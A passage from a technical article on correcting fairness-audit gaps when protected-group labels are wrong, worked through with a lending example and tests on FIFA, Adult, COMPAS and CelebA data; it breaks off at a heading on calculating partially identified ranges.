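Here ĥ lists the measured acceptance rates by label and h the true rates by group, among people with one outcome. The diagonal matrices Λ̂ and Λ hold the shares of these people with each label and in each true group, respectively. The lender has 5,000 applicants who would repay, with measured acceptance rates of 78.5% for the majority label and 64.4% for the minority label. Multiplying these rates by Λ̂ gives the shares of the 5,000 who are accepted with each label, 64.4% and 11.6%. Multiplying by the inverse of Tᵀ then gives the shares who are accepted and belong to each true group, 64% and 12%. Dividing by the true group shares, 80% and 20%, gives true acceptance rates of 80% and 60%. These are the steps of the count method, except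 that the counts are divided by 5,000.

Mozannar and colleagues also recover the group totals before the rates, using the matrix of a privacy scheme.

Zhu and colleagues, however, calculate their equalized-odds figure by averaging the gaps over outcomes, decisions and pairs of groups. For this lender it would be 15 points, the average of 20 and 10, so the classifier would just meet a tolerance of 15. An auditor whose tolerance is meant for the larger gap should use the corrected rates and ignore the average.

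If the validation sample is drawn from the audited population, the auditor can also correct the counts without inverting the transition matrix. In 1990 the epidemiologist Marshall proposed multiplying the recorded counts by the reverse probabilities, the chances of each true group given the label. This is confusingly called the "inverse matrix method". In the lender's survey, 210 of the 290 accepted people with the minority label said they belonged to the minority, as did 18 of the 322 accepted people with the majority label. The estimated number of accepted minority members is therefore 580 × 210/290 + 3,220 × 18/322 = 420 + 180 = 600. The estimated counts can't be negative, and in the simulations of *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* this method was always more precise than the matrix method.

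Marshall's method needs separate probabilities that a label is correct for accepted and rejected people, even when the labelling errors are random, because the share of minority members differs between the two. Among the lender's applicants who would repay, 72% of the minority labels are correct for accepted people and 88% for rejected people. An auditor who used the combined figure of 78% for both, and did the same for the majority label, would get a "corrected" gap of 9.2 points. This is further from the true gap than the uncorrected 14.1 points, because averaging over the labels mixes the groups a second time.

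### With two groups, the correction divides by the shrinkage factor

Let m be the acceptance rate of everyone with a given outcome, which does not depend on the labels, and let q be the share of these people with label 1. Writing the corrected rate of group 1 in terms of the measured rates gives

r₁ = (qm₁ − e₀m) / (q − e₀).

Subtracting m from both sides, and using m = qm₁ + (1 − q)m₀, leaves

r₁ − m = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / (q − e₀).

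The true rates also average to m, so r₁ − m equals (1 − π)(r₁ − r₀), where π is group 1's true share. Since q − e₀ equals π(1 − e₀ − e₁),

r₁ − r₀ = (m₁ − m₀) · q(1 − q) / (π(1 − π)(1 − e₀ − e₁)).

If the labels are better than random, this divides the measured gap by the shrinkage factor. For the lender, the corrected gaps are 14.1/0.705 = 20 and 7.3/0.729 = 10. If the labels are worse than random, 1 − e₀ − e₁ is negative, so the correction also restores the gap's true sign. The auditor can compute π as (q − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁).

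The correction enlarges the random error as well as the gap, so a larger corrected gap is not stronger evidence that a gap exists. *The Analysis of Multivariate Misclassified Data* (Van den Hout and van der Heijden, 2004) gives an example from a survey that asked 1,308 people on benefits whether they had done odd jobs without reporting them. A privacy scheme scrambled the answers with known probabilities. The odds of having done unreported jobs were 1.26 times as high for men as for women before correction and 1.96 times as high afterwards, but the 95% interval widened from 0.99–1.61 to 0.90–4.29. A significance test of the difference gave exactly the same result on the corrected and uncorrected tables.

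With three or more groups, no single factor corrects every gap, and the correction can make some gaps smaller. In the earlier example with true rates of 90%, 70% and 50%, the records list 300 members of the lowest group as middle. Suppose the lowest group has 1,000 members, and the records show 1,000 people with the middle label, 640 of them accepted, and 700 with the lowest label, 350 of them accepted. Dividing the lowest label's counts by 0.7 gives 1,000 people, 500 of them accepted. Subtracting the 300 mislabeled people, 150 of whom were accepted, from the middle label's counts leaves 700 people, 490 of them accepted, or 70%. The middle group's gap to the top group falls from 26 percentage points to 20.

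### A matrix that fits the people in the audit

Zhu and colleagues prove that the correction has no error when the matrix and the group shares are exactly right. The matrix must describe the people in the audit, because error rates can vary a lot between populations even for one labelling program. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports on an AI model that labels job postings as remote or not. In a set of 3,562 postings with 60 remote ones, it wrongly labelled 0.3% of the non-remote postings as remote. In a set of the same size with 1,403 remote postings, that rate was 2.3%, about eight times as high. If the lender's auditor borrowed an e₀ of 2% from another population, the corrected gap in true positive rates would be 17 points instead of 20.

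The matrix must also fit each outcome separately. Suppose the records misclassify as minority 2% of the majority applicants who would repay and 9% of those who would not. The overall rate is still 5%. If the auditor uses 5% for both outcomes, the corrected gaps are 24.5 and 9.2 points instead of 20 and 10. The simplified version that Zhu and colleagues call "Global" can produce this error because it applies one matrix to both outcomes and both decisions.

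Greenland and Kleinbaum warn that a study's design can itself change the error rates. Suppose the auditor samples 900 applicants who would repay from each labeled group, to have enough people with the minority label. As in the validation survey, choosing people by label distorts the raw error rates. Only about 9% of the minority members in the sample have the wrong label, compared with 30% in the population. Correcting the sample with the population's matrix gives a gap of 25.4 points. The auditor should weight the sample back to the population before applying the matrix.

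### Labels that tell the groups apart

Tᵀ has an inverse only if the recorded labels distinguish every group from the others. It has no inverse when two groups have the same row in T, as with uninformative labels, or when one group's row is a mixture of the others, as with the earlier form that had boxes for only two of three groups. Van den Hout and van der Heijden note that the inverse always exists if every group gets its correct label more than half the time. Xin and colleagues' proxy correctly labelled only 13.4% of the "other" group, so it does not meet this condition, but its matrix may still have an inverse.

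A matrix can also have an inverse that is of little use because it magnifies small changes in the label counts. In the data of Pipal and colleagues, surname-only labels were right for 16.7% of Black voters. In an audit that compared Black people with everyone else, 1 − e₀ − e₁ would be at most 0.167, so one extra or missing label would change the corrected number of Black people by at least six.

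### One matrix, or one for each decision

If labelling errors are related to the decisions, a global matrix can make the audit worse. In the earlier example of an invented gap, the classifier accepts 70% of applicants who would repay in each group, but the records mislabel 40% of accepted and 10% of rejected minority members. Their overall error rate is 31%, so an auditor who uses a global matrix divides by 1 − 0.05 − 0.31 = 0.64.

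With local matrices, the auditor corrects accepted and rejected people separately and adds the results to get the group totals. Among the accepted, 560 of 3,500 have the minority label, which gives (560 − 0.05 × 3,500)/0.55 = 700 minority members. Among the rejected, 330 of 1,500 have the label, which gives (330 − 0.05 × 1,500)/0.85 = 300.

| Applicants who would repay | Recorded | Global matrix | Local matrices |
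| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority, accepted | 560 | 602 | 700 |
| Minority, rejected | 330 | 398 | 300 |
| Minority true positive rate | 62.9% | 60.2% | 70% |
| Majority true positive rate | 71.5% | 72.5% | 70% |
| Gap (points) | 8.6 | 12.3 | 0 |

The global matrix gives the correct number of minority members, 1,000, but counts 98 accepted people as rejected. Dividing the measured gap by the shrinkage factor restores the true gap but also magnifies D, the amount added by the link between errors and decisions. Here the true gap is zero, so D is the entire measured gap of 8.6 points, and dividing by 0.70 increases it to 12.3.

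A global matrix also fails in the opposite example, where the true gap is 20 points. It raises the measured gap only from 5.7 points to 7.7, so the classifier would still pass the audit after correction.

Local matrices remove this problem in theory, but each must be invertible, and the auditor must estimate twice as many error rates. Zhu and colleagues' formula also takes the true group shares as a separate input. If the auditor gets these shares from another source instead of adding up the corrected counts, a group's acceptance and rejection rates may not sum to 100%.

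Medical researchers also choose between one set of error rates and two. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* uses a study of sudden infant death and antibiotics in pregnancy, in which mothers' answers sometimes disagreed with medical records. The odds ratio was 1.12 before correction, 1.26 after correction with the same error rates for mothers of infants who died and other mothers, and 1.31 with separate rates. Tang and colleagues fit each such model and keep the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter. An auditor with a validation sample could choose between global and local matrices in the same way, but a small sample may favour the global matrix only because it contains too few errors to show a difference in error rates.

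### Correct outcomes

Correcting the group labels does not fix errors in the recorded outcomes. Suppose the lender's data record 10% of the applicants who would not repay as repayers, regardless of group or decision. The recorded repayers then include 300 extra majority applicants, 30 of them accepted, and 200 extra minority applicants, 40 of them accepted. Even with every group label right, the measured true positive rates are 75.1% for the majority and 53.3% for the minority. The gap of 21.8 points is too large because the extra applicants make up a sixth of the minority's recorded repayers but only 7% of the majority's.

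If the auditor knows how often the outcomes are wrong, a larger matrix can correct errors in both group and outcome. Its four categories are the combinations of group and outcome, and the auditor applies its inverse separately to accepted and rejected people. When the two kinds of error are independent, each entry is the product of two probabilities. For example, a majority applicant who would not repay has a 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% chance of being recorded as a minority applicant who would. Tang and colleagues also allow the errors to depend on each other, but then the auditor needs a validation sample with both the true group and the true outcome. A lender cannot easily get one, because it never sees whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

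### Categories that match

The matrix method needs as many labels as groups, but a proxy that leaves some people unlabelled adds a column to T. In Pipal and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no label to 67.5% of White and 29.4% of Asian voters. The auditor can drop the extra column and invert the rest, without rescaling the remaining entries to make each row sum to one. The corrected counts then include the unlabelled people, provided that missing labels, like wrong ones, are unrelated to the decision within each group and outcome. The auditor can still use the dropped column as a check, by comparing the number of unlabelled people it implies with the actual number.

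Rescaling the rows to sum to one estimates the groups only among people with a label. Pipal and colleagues don't restrict their own estimates this way because it would hide selection bias.

When there are more groups than labels, many sets of true rates fit the data. Merging groups can make the number of groups equal the number of labels, but it can also break conditional independence. Suppose the lender's 1,000 minority applicants who would repay consist of two communities of 500. The classifier accepts 80% of the first, whose labels are wrong 40% of the time, and 40% of the second, whose labels are wrong 20% of the time. Within each community, label errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. In the merged group, however, 33% of accepted people and 25% of rejected people have the wrong label, because most of the accepted people come from the first community. Correcting with a global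 matrix that uses the correct average error rate of 30% would give a gap of 23.8 points instead of the true 20.

### Negative counts and rates above 100%

Inverting the matrix can give a negative estimate of a group's size. Suppose a small branch of the lender has 200 applicants who would repay. With an e₀ of 5%, about 10 would be expected to have the minority label even if all 200 belonged to the majority. If only nine have it, the corrected number of minority members is (9 − 10)/0.65, or about −1.5.

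If 12 applicants have the minority label and 11 of them were accepted, the correction estimates 3.1 minority members and 4.6 accepted minority members, an acceptance rate of 150%. The rate exceeds 100% because the corrected number of rejected minority members is negative, (1 − 0.05 × 40)/0.65 ≈ −1.5.

Negative counts arise when no real population would, on average, produce the recorded numbers under the matrix. This is often due to chance in a small sample, but in a large one it usually means that the matrix is wrong or that a global matrix has been used in place of two different local ones. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* attributes negative counts to labels that are worse than random, but that is not the general cause. A matrix for such labels returns the right counts if it fits the data, and the branch's labels are far better than random.

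The full set of the lender's applicants is large enough for such a check. Among the accepted applicants who would repay, 15.3% have the minority label, so the auditor could rule out an e₀ of 16%, which would imply a negative number of accepted minority members. But with e₁ at 30%, any e₀ from zero to 15% gives possible counts, so getting possible counts is weak evidence that the matrix is right.

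Van den Hout and van der Heijden found a clear case of a wrong matrix in the benefits survey. To hide their answers, respondents drew cards and named a colour that matched the truth with a probability of 80%. For two of the questions together, inverting the matrix gives an estimate of −123 people who had held a legal job without reporting it but had not done unreported odd jobs. For three questions, the researchers estimated the true counts without allowing negative ones, multiplied them by the matrix, and compared the resulting predictions with the recorded answers. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the mismatch, was 38.5, but it never exceeded 9.3 in 100 simulated surveys in which everyone followed the rules. The likely explanation is that some respondents distrusted the scheme and always named the colour that suggested innocence. An auditor can run the same simulation with group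 labels.

When chance is the more likely cause, the simplest remedy is to replace an impossible value with the nearest possible one. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, sets a corrected share to zero if it is negative and to one if it is above one. An auditor who changes one count this way has to adjust the other to match. For instance, if the auditor sets the branch's negative number of minority members to zero, the majority has to be reduced from 201.5 to 200.

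Maximum likelihood is a more systematic method that finds the nonnegative true counts that make the recorded counts most probable. If ordinary inversion gives no negative counts, the two methods agree. Van den Hout and van der Heijden use the EM algorithm, which starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly. Suppose the auditor guesses that half of the lender's 3,800 accepted applicants who would repay belong to the minority. Given that guess and T, the auditor would expect 93% of the 580 people labeled minority and 24% of the 3,220 labeled majority to be minority members, or 1,314 people in all. Repeating the calculation from 1,314 gives 972, and further rounds approach 600.

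In the branch with the rate of 150%, the maximum-likelihood estimate still has 4.6 accepted minority members but no rejected ones, so the rate becomes 100%. In the branch with nine minority labels, the estimate may have no minority members, which leaves their acceptance rate undefined. The auditor should then report that the data cannot give a rate for this group, and not treat the missing gap as zero.

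## How accurate corrected gaps are

In the lending example, the correction recovers the true gap of 20 points because every count equals its expected value and the auditor has the right matrix. In a real audit, the counts vary by chance, and the matrix is an estimate that may be badly wrong.

### Chance errors grow with the gap

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For the measured gap among the 5,000 applicants who would repay, it is

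√(0.644 × 0.356 / 900 + 0.785 × 0.215 / 4,100) = 0.017,

or 1.7 points. Dividing the gap by the shrinkage factor of 0.705 divides the standard error by about the same number, which makes it 2.4 points. To bring it back down to 1.7, the auditor would need about twice as many applicants. The 95% interval for the corrected gap runs from 15.2 to 24.8 points, so it only just excludes the tolerance of 15.

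The gap estimate is much less precise when one group is small. If the minority made up 5% of these 5,000 applicants instead of 20%, the standard error would be 3.2 points with perfect labels and 5.8 after correction. The interval around a corrected gap of 20 points would run from about 9 to 31.

An auditor who reports the gap without its sign also overstates small gaps. Even if the lender's true gap were zero, the corrected gap would average about 2 points in absolute value.

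### Adding the uncertainty in the matrix

These figures treat the error rates as known. If the auditor estimated them from a sample, the delta method shows how much that adds. It multiplies the standard error of each error rate by the amount the corrected gap moves when that rate changes slightly. For the lender, raising e₀ (the share of the majority recorded as minority) by one percentage point raises the corrected gap by 1.23 points. Raising e₁ (the share of the minority recorded as majority) by one point raises it by only 0.08. If the sample is separate from the audit data, the variances add:

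variance of the corrected gap ≈ V + 1.23² × variance of e₀ + 0.08² × variance of e₁,

where V is the variance with a known matrix.

Suppose the auditor learns the true groups of 500 other randomly chosen applicants who would repay. About 400 belong to the majority and 100 to the minority, so the standard errors are 1.1 points for e₀ and 4.6 for e₁. Although e₁ is four times as uncertain, it contributes only 0.4 points to the error in the gap, compared with 1.3 from e₀. The gap's total standard error rises from 2.4 to 2.8 points, and the interval widens to 14.5 to 25.5, which includes the tolerance.

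*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that readers need a baseline to separate the effect of missing group labels from an audit's ordinary variation. The baseline here is an audit of the same size with perfect labels, which would wrongly put the gap below 15 points about 1 time in 700, compared with about 1 in 27 for the corrected audit.

The bootstrap gives an interval without derivatives. The auditor resamples the validation data with replacement and re-estimates the matrix, then resamples the audit data in the same way and corrects the gap with the new matrix. After the auditor repeats this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the corrected gaps form the interval. Resampling only the audit data would treat the matrix as exact. If the validated people are also in the audit data, the auditor should resample people's complete records once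 per repetition and use that sample for both the matrix and the gap.

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) points out that errors in the BISG estimates can also carry through to the final gap. Redrawing the lender's applicants leaves the census tables unchanged, so the interval does not reflect errors in those tables.

Neither method is reliable for very small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) found that the bootstrap fails much as the usual normal approximation does, even when every group label is correct. Many redrawn samples have no one in some category, such as accepted members of the group, so the intervals are off-centre and too narrow. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends Bayesian Dirichlet-multinomial intervals instead when any count is in single digits.

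Correction makes the problem worse because it subtracts the expected number of wrong labels from counts that are already small. The lender's small branch has 12 minority labels, and 10 of them could be majority members labeled by mistake. If the sample were redrawn many times, about a third of the samples would contain 10 or fewer minority labels, making the corrected estimate of the group's size zero or negative.

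### A guarantee for privacy noise

When a privacy scheme produced the errors, the auditor knows the matrix, and only the counts are uncertain. Mozannar and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error for classifiers that do not use the stored label. Let n be the number of people in the data, K the number of groups, and p the smallest share of all n people formed by any combination of group and outcome. If n is at least 8 ln(8K/δ)/p, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimated gap is within

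√(ln(16/δ) / (2n)) × 4C² / p²

of the true one, where C = (K − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1). C measures the cost of privacy. It is close to 1 when ε is large and about K − 1 times 1/ε when ε is small.

The lender has 10,000 applicants, and the rarest combination is a minority member who would repay, so p is 0.1. Suppose the lender's labelling errors came instead from a scheme with ε = 1.1, which leaves 75% of labels right. C is then 1.5, and the error is below 15.3, or 1,530 percentage points, with 95% probability. This bound is uninformative because no gap can exceed 100 points. To bring it below 5 points, the lender would need about 930 million applicants.

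The actual error is far smaller than Mozannar and colleagues' bound. The delta method gives a standard error of 3.8 points for the corrected gap in true positive rates, so the 95% interval extends about 7.4 points either way. The bound has to hold for every population and classifier, so it is useful for showing how the difficulty grows but not as a margin of error.

The bound also exaggerates how quickly the error grows as groups get smaller. Halving p makes the bound four times as wide, so keeping its width constant takes 16 times as many people. Under this scheme, halving the minority's share somewhat less than doubles the standard error, so four times as many people are enough to offset it. Strengthening privacy by reducing ε from 1.1 to 0.5 makes the bound almost three times as wide.

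### When the matrix is wrong

A larger sample reduces random error but not the error from a wrong transition matrix. The next table shows how much the minority's corrected rate changes as the assumed e₀ varies, with e₁ held at its true value of 30%.

| Assumed e₀ | Estimated minority members | Minority true positive rate | Corrected gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,286 | 64.4% | 15.6 |
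| 2% | 1,176 | 63.0% | 17.0 |
| 5% (correct) | 1,000 | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| 10% | 667 | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| 15% | 273 | 6.7% | 73.3 |
| 17% | 94 | −132% | impossible |

If the auditor sets e₀ at 10% instead of 5%, the corrected gap rises from 20 points to 30. At 18%, the formula divides by zero, because 18% of these applicants have the minority label and misclassified majority members would account for all of those labels.

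Overstating e₀ causes a larger error than understating it. The uncorrected gap is 5.9 points too small. Correcting with any assumed e₀ from zero to about 8.5% gives a smaller error, but higher values give a larger one. An auditor with a range of plausible values for e₀ should therefore calculate the gap at both ends, and not expect the errors to cancel.

The estimated size of the minority can help reveal a wrong value of e₀. With e₀ set to 10%, the corrected estimate is 667 minority members, or 13% of the applicants who would repay. If the auditor has good reason to expect about 20%, that value of e₀ is suspect.

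Mistakes about e₁ matter much less for this lender. Any value from 10% to 40% gives a corrected gap between 18.9 and 21 points, because the minority members mislabelled as majority are few compared with the actual majority. Among the applicants who would not repay, 40% of whom belong to the minority, setting e₀ at 10% raises the corrected gap only from 10 points to 11.4.

Zhu and colleagues proved that correcting with an imperfect matrix gives a more accurate gap than not correcting if the error in the estimated matrix is below a threshold. The threshold is higher when the proxy is less accurate and when the true gap is large compared with the acceptance rates. The proof covers gaps in overall acceptance rates between two groups of equal size and assumes conditional independence.

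The condition is very conservative, so failing it is no reason to abandon a correction. Suppose the two groups' true rates are 80% and 60% and each group's labels are wrong 20% of the time, but the auditor assumes 15%. The measured gap is 12 points and the corrected gap is 17.1, much closer to the true 20. The correction still fails the condition, because the error in the matrix is 0.14 on Zhu and colleagues' scale and the threshold is 0.10.

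### Tests on people whose group is known

Researchers can test a correction on data that include everyone's true group. They hide the group, estimate the gap and compare the estimate with the true gap. The main experiments date from 2021 and 2022, and their results depend heavily on whether the labelling errors fit the correction's assumptions.

#### Footballers and incomes

Awasthi and colleagues ran one test on their 2,883 footballers from the video game FIFA 20, for whom conditional independence is plausible. A classifier predicted whether each player earned more than the median wage, and a second program guessed nationality from names and was wrong for 25% of players. The researchers split the players at random 100 times. Each time, they trained both programs on 1,500 players, measured the gap in true positive rates on 1,133 others, and drew players with known nationality from the remaining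 250. The measured gap averaged 14 percentage points.

| Estimate of the gap | Average error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 8.3 |
| Corrected, 100 labelled players | 5.4 |
| Corrected, 250 labelled players | 4.6 |
| Directly from 100 labelled players | 8.4 |

The correction was more accurate than both alternatives, but its average error of 5.4 points is still large for a gap of 14. The labelled players also came from the same data as the audited players, so the error rates fitted the audit better than rates taken from other data might.

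Conditional independence clearly fails on Adult, a US census dataset. The uncorrected gap was the most accurate there, followed by the corrected gap and then the gap estimated directly from the labelled people.

This is probably because the original estimate was already too high. In Awasthi and colleagues' comparison of seven gender proxies, the random forest measured a gap of 12.4 points where the true gap was 11.5. The correction divides by a number below 1, so it can only enlarge the gap. With a shrinkage factor of 0.7, 12.4 points would become 17.7. The uncorrected estimate was close because mixing and the link between errors and decisions happened to offset each other, which an auditor could not have known without the true groups.

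#### Criminal defendants

Zhu and colleagues tested their method on seven models that predict reoffending in COMPAS, with race recorded as Black or non-Black. Their three name-based proxies were right for 69% of people on average, and the matrices came from the agreement between these proxies, not from true groups. The results for the random forest, in points, were:

| | True gap | Uncorrected | Weighted by probabilities | Global matrix | Local matrices |
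| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equalized odds (average) | 19.5 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| True positive rate | 24.3 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 8.8 |

The equalized-odds error was 46% of the true gap without correction, 19% with a global matrix and 44% with local matrices. For the true positive rate, the error was larger with local matrices (64%) than without correction (54%). The global matrix reduced the error for all seven models but still underestimated every gap, as one would expect from name-based proxies that share mistakes.

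Correction with a global matrix also reversed the order of two similar models. The decision tree's true equalized-odds gap was 20.1 points and the random forest's was 19.5. The uncorrected gaps, 10.9 and 10.6, preserved that order, but the corrected gaps were 15.5 and 15.9. An auditor should not use corrected gaps to choose between models that differ this little.

With three racial groups instead of two, the global matrix again improved the equalized-odds estimate for all seven models, while local matrices made it worse for four of them.

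Zhu and colleagues think the global matrix does better here because each local estimate contains errors that the inversion magnifies, while a single matrix averages over more people. The global matrix can be wrong for accepted and rejected people separately and still give a smaller total error. The labelling errors in COMPAS may therefore still have been related to the decisions, if the bias from ignoring that link was smaller than the error from estimating it.

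Weighting each person by a proxy's probabilities gave the worst results for the random forest, although *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* cites earlier work in which assigning people to categories caused more error than using probabilities. The two methods depend on different assumptions. Weighting gives the right gap if decisions are unrelated to true group among people with the same proxy probability and outcome. Under conditional independence, this condition fails whenever a true gap exists, and weighting shrinks the gap more than labels do. For the lender, weighting gives a gap of 9.2 points, compared with 14.1 from the labels.

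#### Faces with added noise

The third data set, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. The classifier predicted whether a person was smiling, and the protected attribute was gender. Zhu and colleagues had a single proxy, which was right for 92.6% of people, and they switched some of its labels at random to suit the method's assumptions. They used the labels of similar-looking people in place of the other two proxies, and found those people with six face-recognition models.

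With 40% of both genders' labels switched, the uncorrected equalized-odds gap was about 79% too small. A global matrix reduced the error to between 8% and 51%, depending on the face-recognition model. With local matrices, the error ranged from 8% to 178%. It exceeded 100% for three of the six models, so reporting a gap of zero would have been more accurate for those three. The study's main text gives detailed results only for the model with the 8% error.

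When many group labels are wrong, a small mistake in the estimated error rates can make the corrected gap very inaccurate. If two groups are the same size and 40% of the labels in each are wrong, the measured gap is 0.2 times the true gap, so the correction should divide by 0.2. An auditor who estimates the error rates at 45% divides by 0.1 instead and gets a gap twice the true one.

With no added noise, the uncorrected equalized-odds error was only 4%, and correcting with a global matrix increased the error for five of the six face-recognition models. Zhu and colleagues recommend correction when the proxy is wrong for at least 15% of people or the true gap is at least 10 points. This rule fits their own data but fails on the Adult dataset, where the random forest guessed gender wrongly for 15.5% of people and the gap was 11.5 points, yet correction made the estimate worse.

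### Using the labelled people directly

An auditor who has asked some applicants for their true group can also compute the gap using only those who answered, which requires neither a transition matrix nor conditional independence. Mozannar and colleagues show that this estimate approaches the true gap as the sample grows if, within each group and outcome, answering is unrelated to the decision. This holds even if minority members answer less often than majority members.

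The estimated gap is biased if accepted applicants answer more often than rejected ones. Suppose 80% of the lender's accepted applicants answer but only 40% of the rejected ones. Among those who would repay, the apparent true positive rates are 89% for the majority and 75% for the minority, so the gap is 14 points instead of 20. The auditor can correct this bias by weighting the respondents, because the decisions are known for everyone.

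The next table compares standard errors, in percentage points, for the lender's gap in true positive rates. It assumes a random sample of labelled applicants who would repay, in addition to the 5,000 in the audit. The figures are approximate, and those for the global matrix hold only under conditional independence.

| Labelled applicants | Labelled people alone | Global matrix | Local matrices | Predict-then-debias |
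| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| 500 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

Correcting with a global matrix is much more precise than direct estimation when few people are labelled, as it was for the footballers. The advantage almost disappears at 2,000 labelled people, because labelling more people improves the matrix but not the 5,000 mislabelled records. Correcting with local matrices is less precise in every row than using the labelled people alone. An auditor who doubts conditional independence and has a random labelled sample like this one would therefore do better to ignore the proxy than to estimate and invert local matrices.

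#### Combining both data sets

The last column of the table uses all the data without assuming conditional independence. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, call the method predict-then-debias. The auditor computes the gap with recorded groups in the large data set, then adds the difference between the true-group gap and the recorded-group gap in the small one:

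estimate = recorded-group gap (large set) + true-group gap (small set) − recorded-group gap (small set).

Suppose the gap in the small sample is 18 points by true group and 13 by recorded group. Using recorded groups makes the gap 5 points too small in that sample, so the auditor adds 5 to the 14.1 points from the large set and gets 19.1. If the label errors are related to the decisions, both recorded-group gaps contain the same bias on average, so the bias cancels.

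Kluger and colleagues reduce the chance error further by multiplying both recorded-group gaps by a weight, which they estimate from the data. The weight gets closer to zero as the recorded groups become less informative about the true gap, and the estimate then gets closer to the one from the labelled people alone. With 500 labelled applicants, the best weight is about 0.6, which lowers the lender's standard error from 4.6 points to the 4.0 in the table. The method also works with weighted, stratified or clustered samples, so the auditor can still question extra people with the minority label.

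Kluger and colleagues tested predict-then-debias on a regression of house prices. Two of the explanatory variables, night-time light and road density, were guesses from satellite images for 38,500 of 40,000 places. Over 10,000 simulations, treating the guesses as true consistently overstated the effect of light. Estimates from the 1,500 complete records alone were right on average but varied so much that they were sometimes further off than the biased estimate. Predict-then-debias was approximately unbiased and varied less. This was not a fairness audit, but a person's group has the same role in an audit as light and road density have here, because the auditor compares decisions by group.

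#### Methods for a different missing variable

Several recent methods sound similar but fill in data other than the protected group. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2026) combine a small labelled set, in which the outcome Y is known, with a large unlabelled one. They report about 50% less variance than with the labelled set alone in two medical audits. Their method requires everyone's group, so it cannot fill in missing groups or replace doubtful ones.

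It also does not solve the lender's problem of unknown repayment, because it assumes that outcomes are missing completely at random. Whether a lender observes repayment depends on the decision being audited.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same two-by-two inverse as the audit, dividing by the sum of the two correct-classification rates minus 1. In that paper, the misclassified variable is a language model's verdict on an answer, and the result is one corrected share. An equalized-odds gap is a difference between two ratios of corrected counts, so the auditor cannot use the paper's confidence interval.

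Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, treat the protected attribute as missing. They compute one gap by weighting people by the proxy's probabilities and another by regressing the decision on the probability of belonging to the minority. For the lender, that probability is 78% for an applicant with the minority label and 7% for one with the majority label. Weighting gives a gap of 9.2 points. The regression gives 14.1 / (0.78 − 0.07), or 20 points with unrounded inputs, which is the same as dividing the measured gap by the shrinkage factor.

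The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold on average. Within each true group, people with a higher proxy probability of being minority members must have lower acceptance rates. Among people with the same proxy probability, true minority members must also have lower acceptance rates. The bounds still work if both relationships are reversed. The auditor checks the conditions on a small labelled sample. In Elzayn and colleagues' tests on voter data, the bounds were up to 5.5 times as tight as those from earlier methods.

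The check is essential because the true gap can lie outside the range of the two estimates. In the example with an invented gap, the estimates are 5.5 and 12.3 points, but the true gap is zero. This happens because the example violates the second condition. Among people with the majority label, minority members had a 90% acceptance rate, compared with 70% for majority members. A labelled sample could reveal this difference, but in a small sample, chance can hide it.

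#### Choosing whom to ask

Awasthi and colleagues also tried to learn more from each question by asking the people whose group was least certain from the proxy. Their active sampling algorithm starts with a random sample of people with Y = 1 to estimate the group shares. It then repeatedly draws a batch, obtains the true group of the people in it whose group is least certain, and updates the error rates, both overall and among accepted people. It stops when these rates barely change. The formula that converts the rates into a gap does not assume conditional independence.

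On the Adult data, this approach needed the true group for far fewer people than random sampling did to reach a given accuracy. Awasthi and colleagues used the true group for everyone they had sampled and the proxy's prediction for the rest. The errors stayed below about 2 points, while direct estimates from small samples could be more than ten times as far off. But in the earlier comparison, the proxy's predictions alone gave a gap within about a point of the true one, so this was an easy case for any method that kept most of those predictions.

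Active sampling can also miss the proxy's confident mistakes, such as an Asian woman whom BISG labels Hispanic because of her husband's surname. It seldom selects people whom the proxy labels confidently, and asking more people may not fix this. The proxy's error rate is unusually high among the people selected, and Awasthi and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee for the result. A safer design gives everyone some chance of selection, with a higher chance for people whose group is uncertain, and weights the answers accordingly. Kluger and colleagues' bootstrap provides valid confidence intervals for large samples chosen this way.

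## What can be said when the matrix is unknown

Auditors who cannot ask anyone for their true group have no validation sample, so they cannot check whether labelling errors are related to the classifier's decisions. They may still know from census tables or another outside source how a proxy relates to group membership. That information is usually consistent with a range of possible gaps. The auditor can report the range or add an assumption that narrows it, sometimes to a single figure.

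### Why proxy data leave a range

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider an auditor who has two data sets that cannot be joined. One contains each person's outcome, decision and proxies, such as surname and address. The other contains proxies and true groups, but no outcomes or decisions.

Among people with the same surname and address area, the auditor knows what fraction the classifier accepted and what fraction belong to the minority, but not what fraction are both. This is because a table of group against decision has four unknown entries, and the known totals give only three independent equations.

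Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap in true positive rates is undetermined if, for some people, the proxy predicts neither their group nor their combination of outcome and decision with certainty. The two populations that Awasthi and colleagues constructed, which have identical data but gaps of zero and 100 points, are an extreme example of this general problem. Collecting more records of either kind would not settle the gap, because the missing information is in neither data set. Economists call such a quantity partially identified, meaning that the data rule out some values but leave more than one possible.

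### Calculating the range

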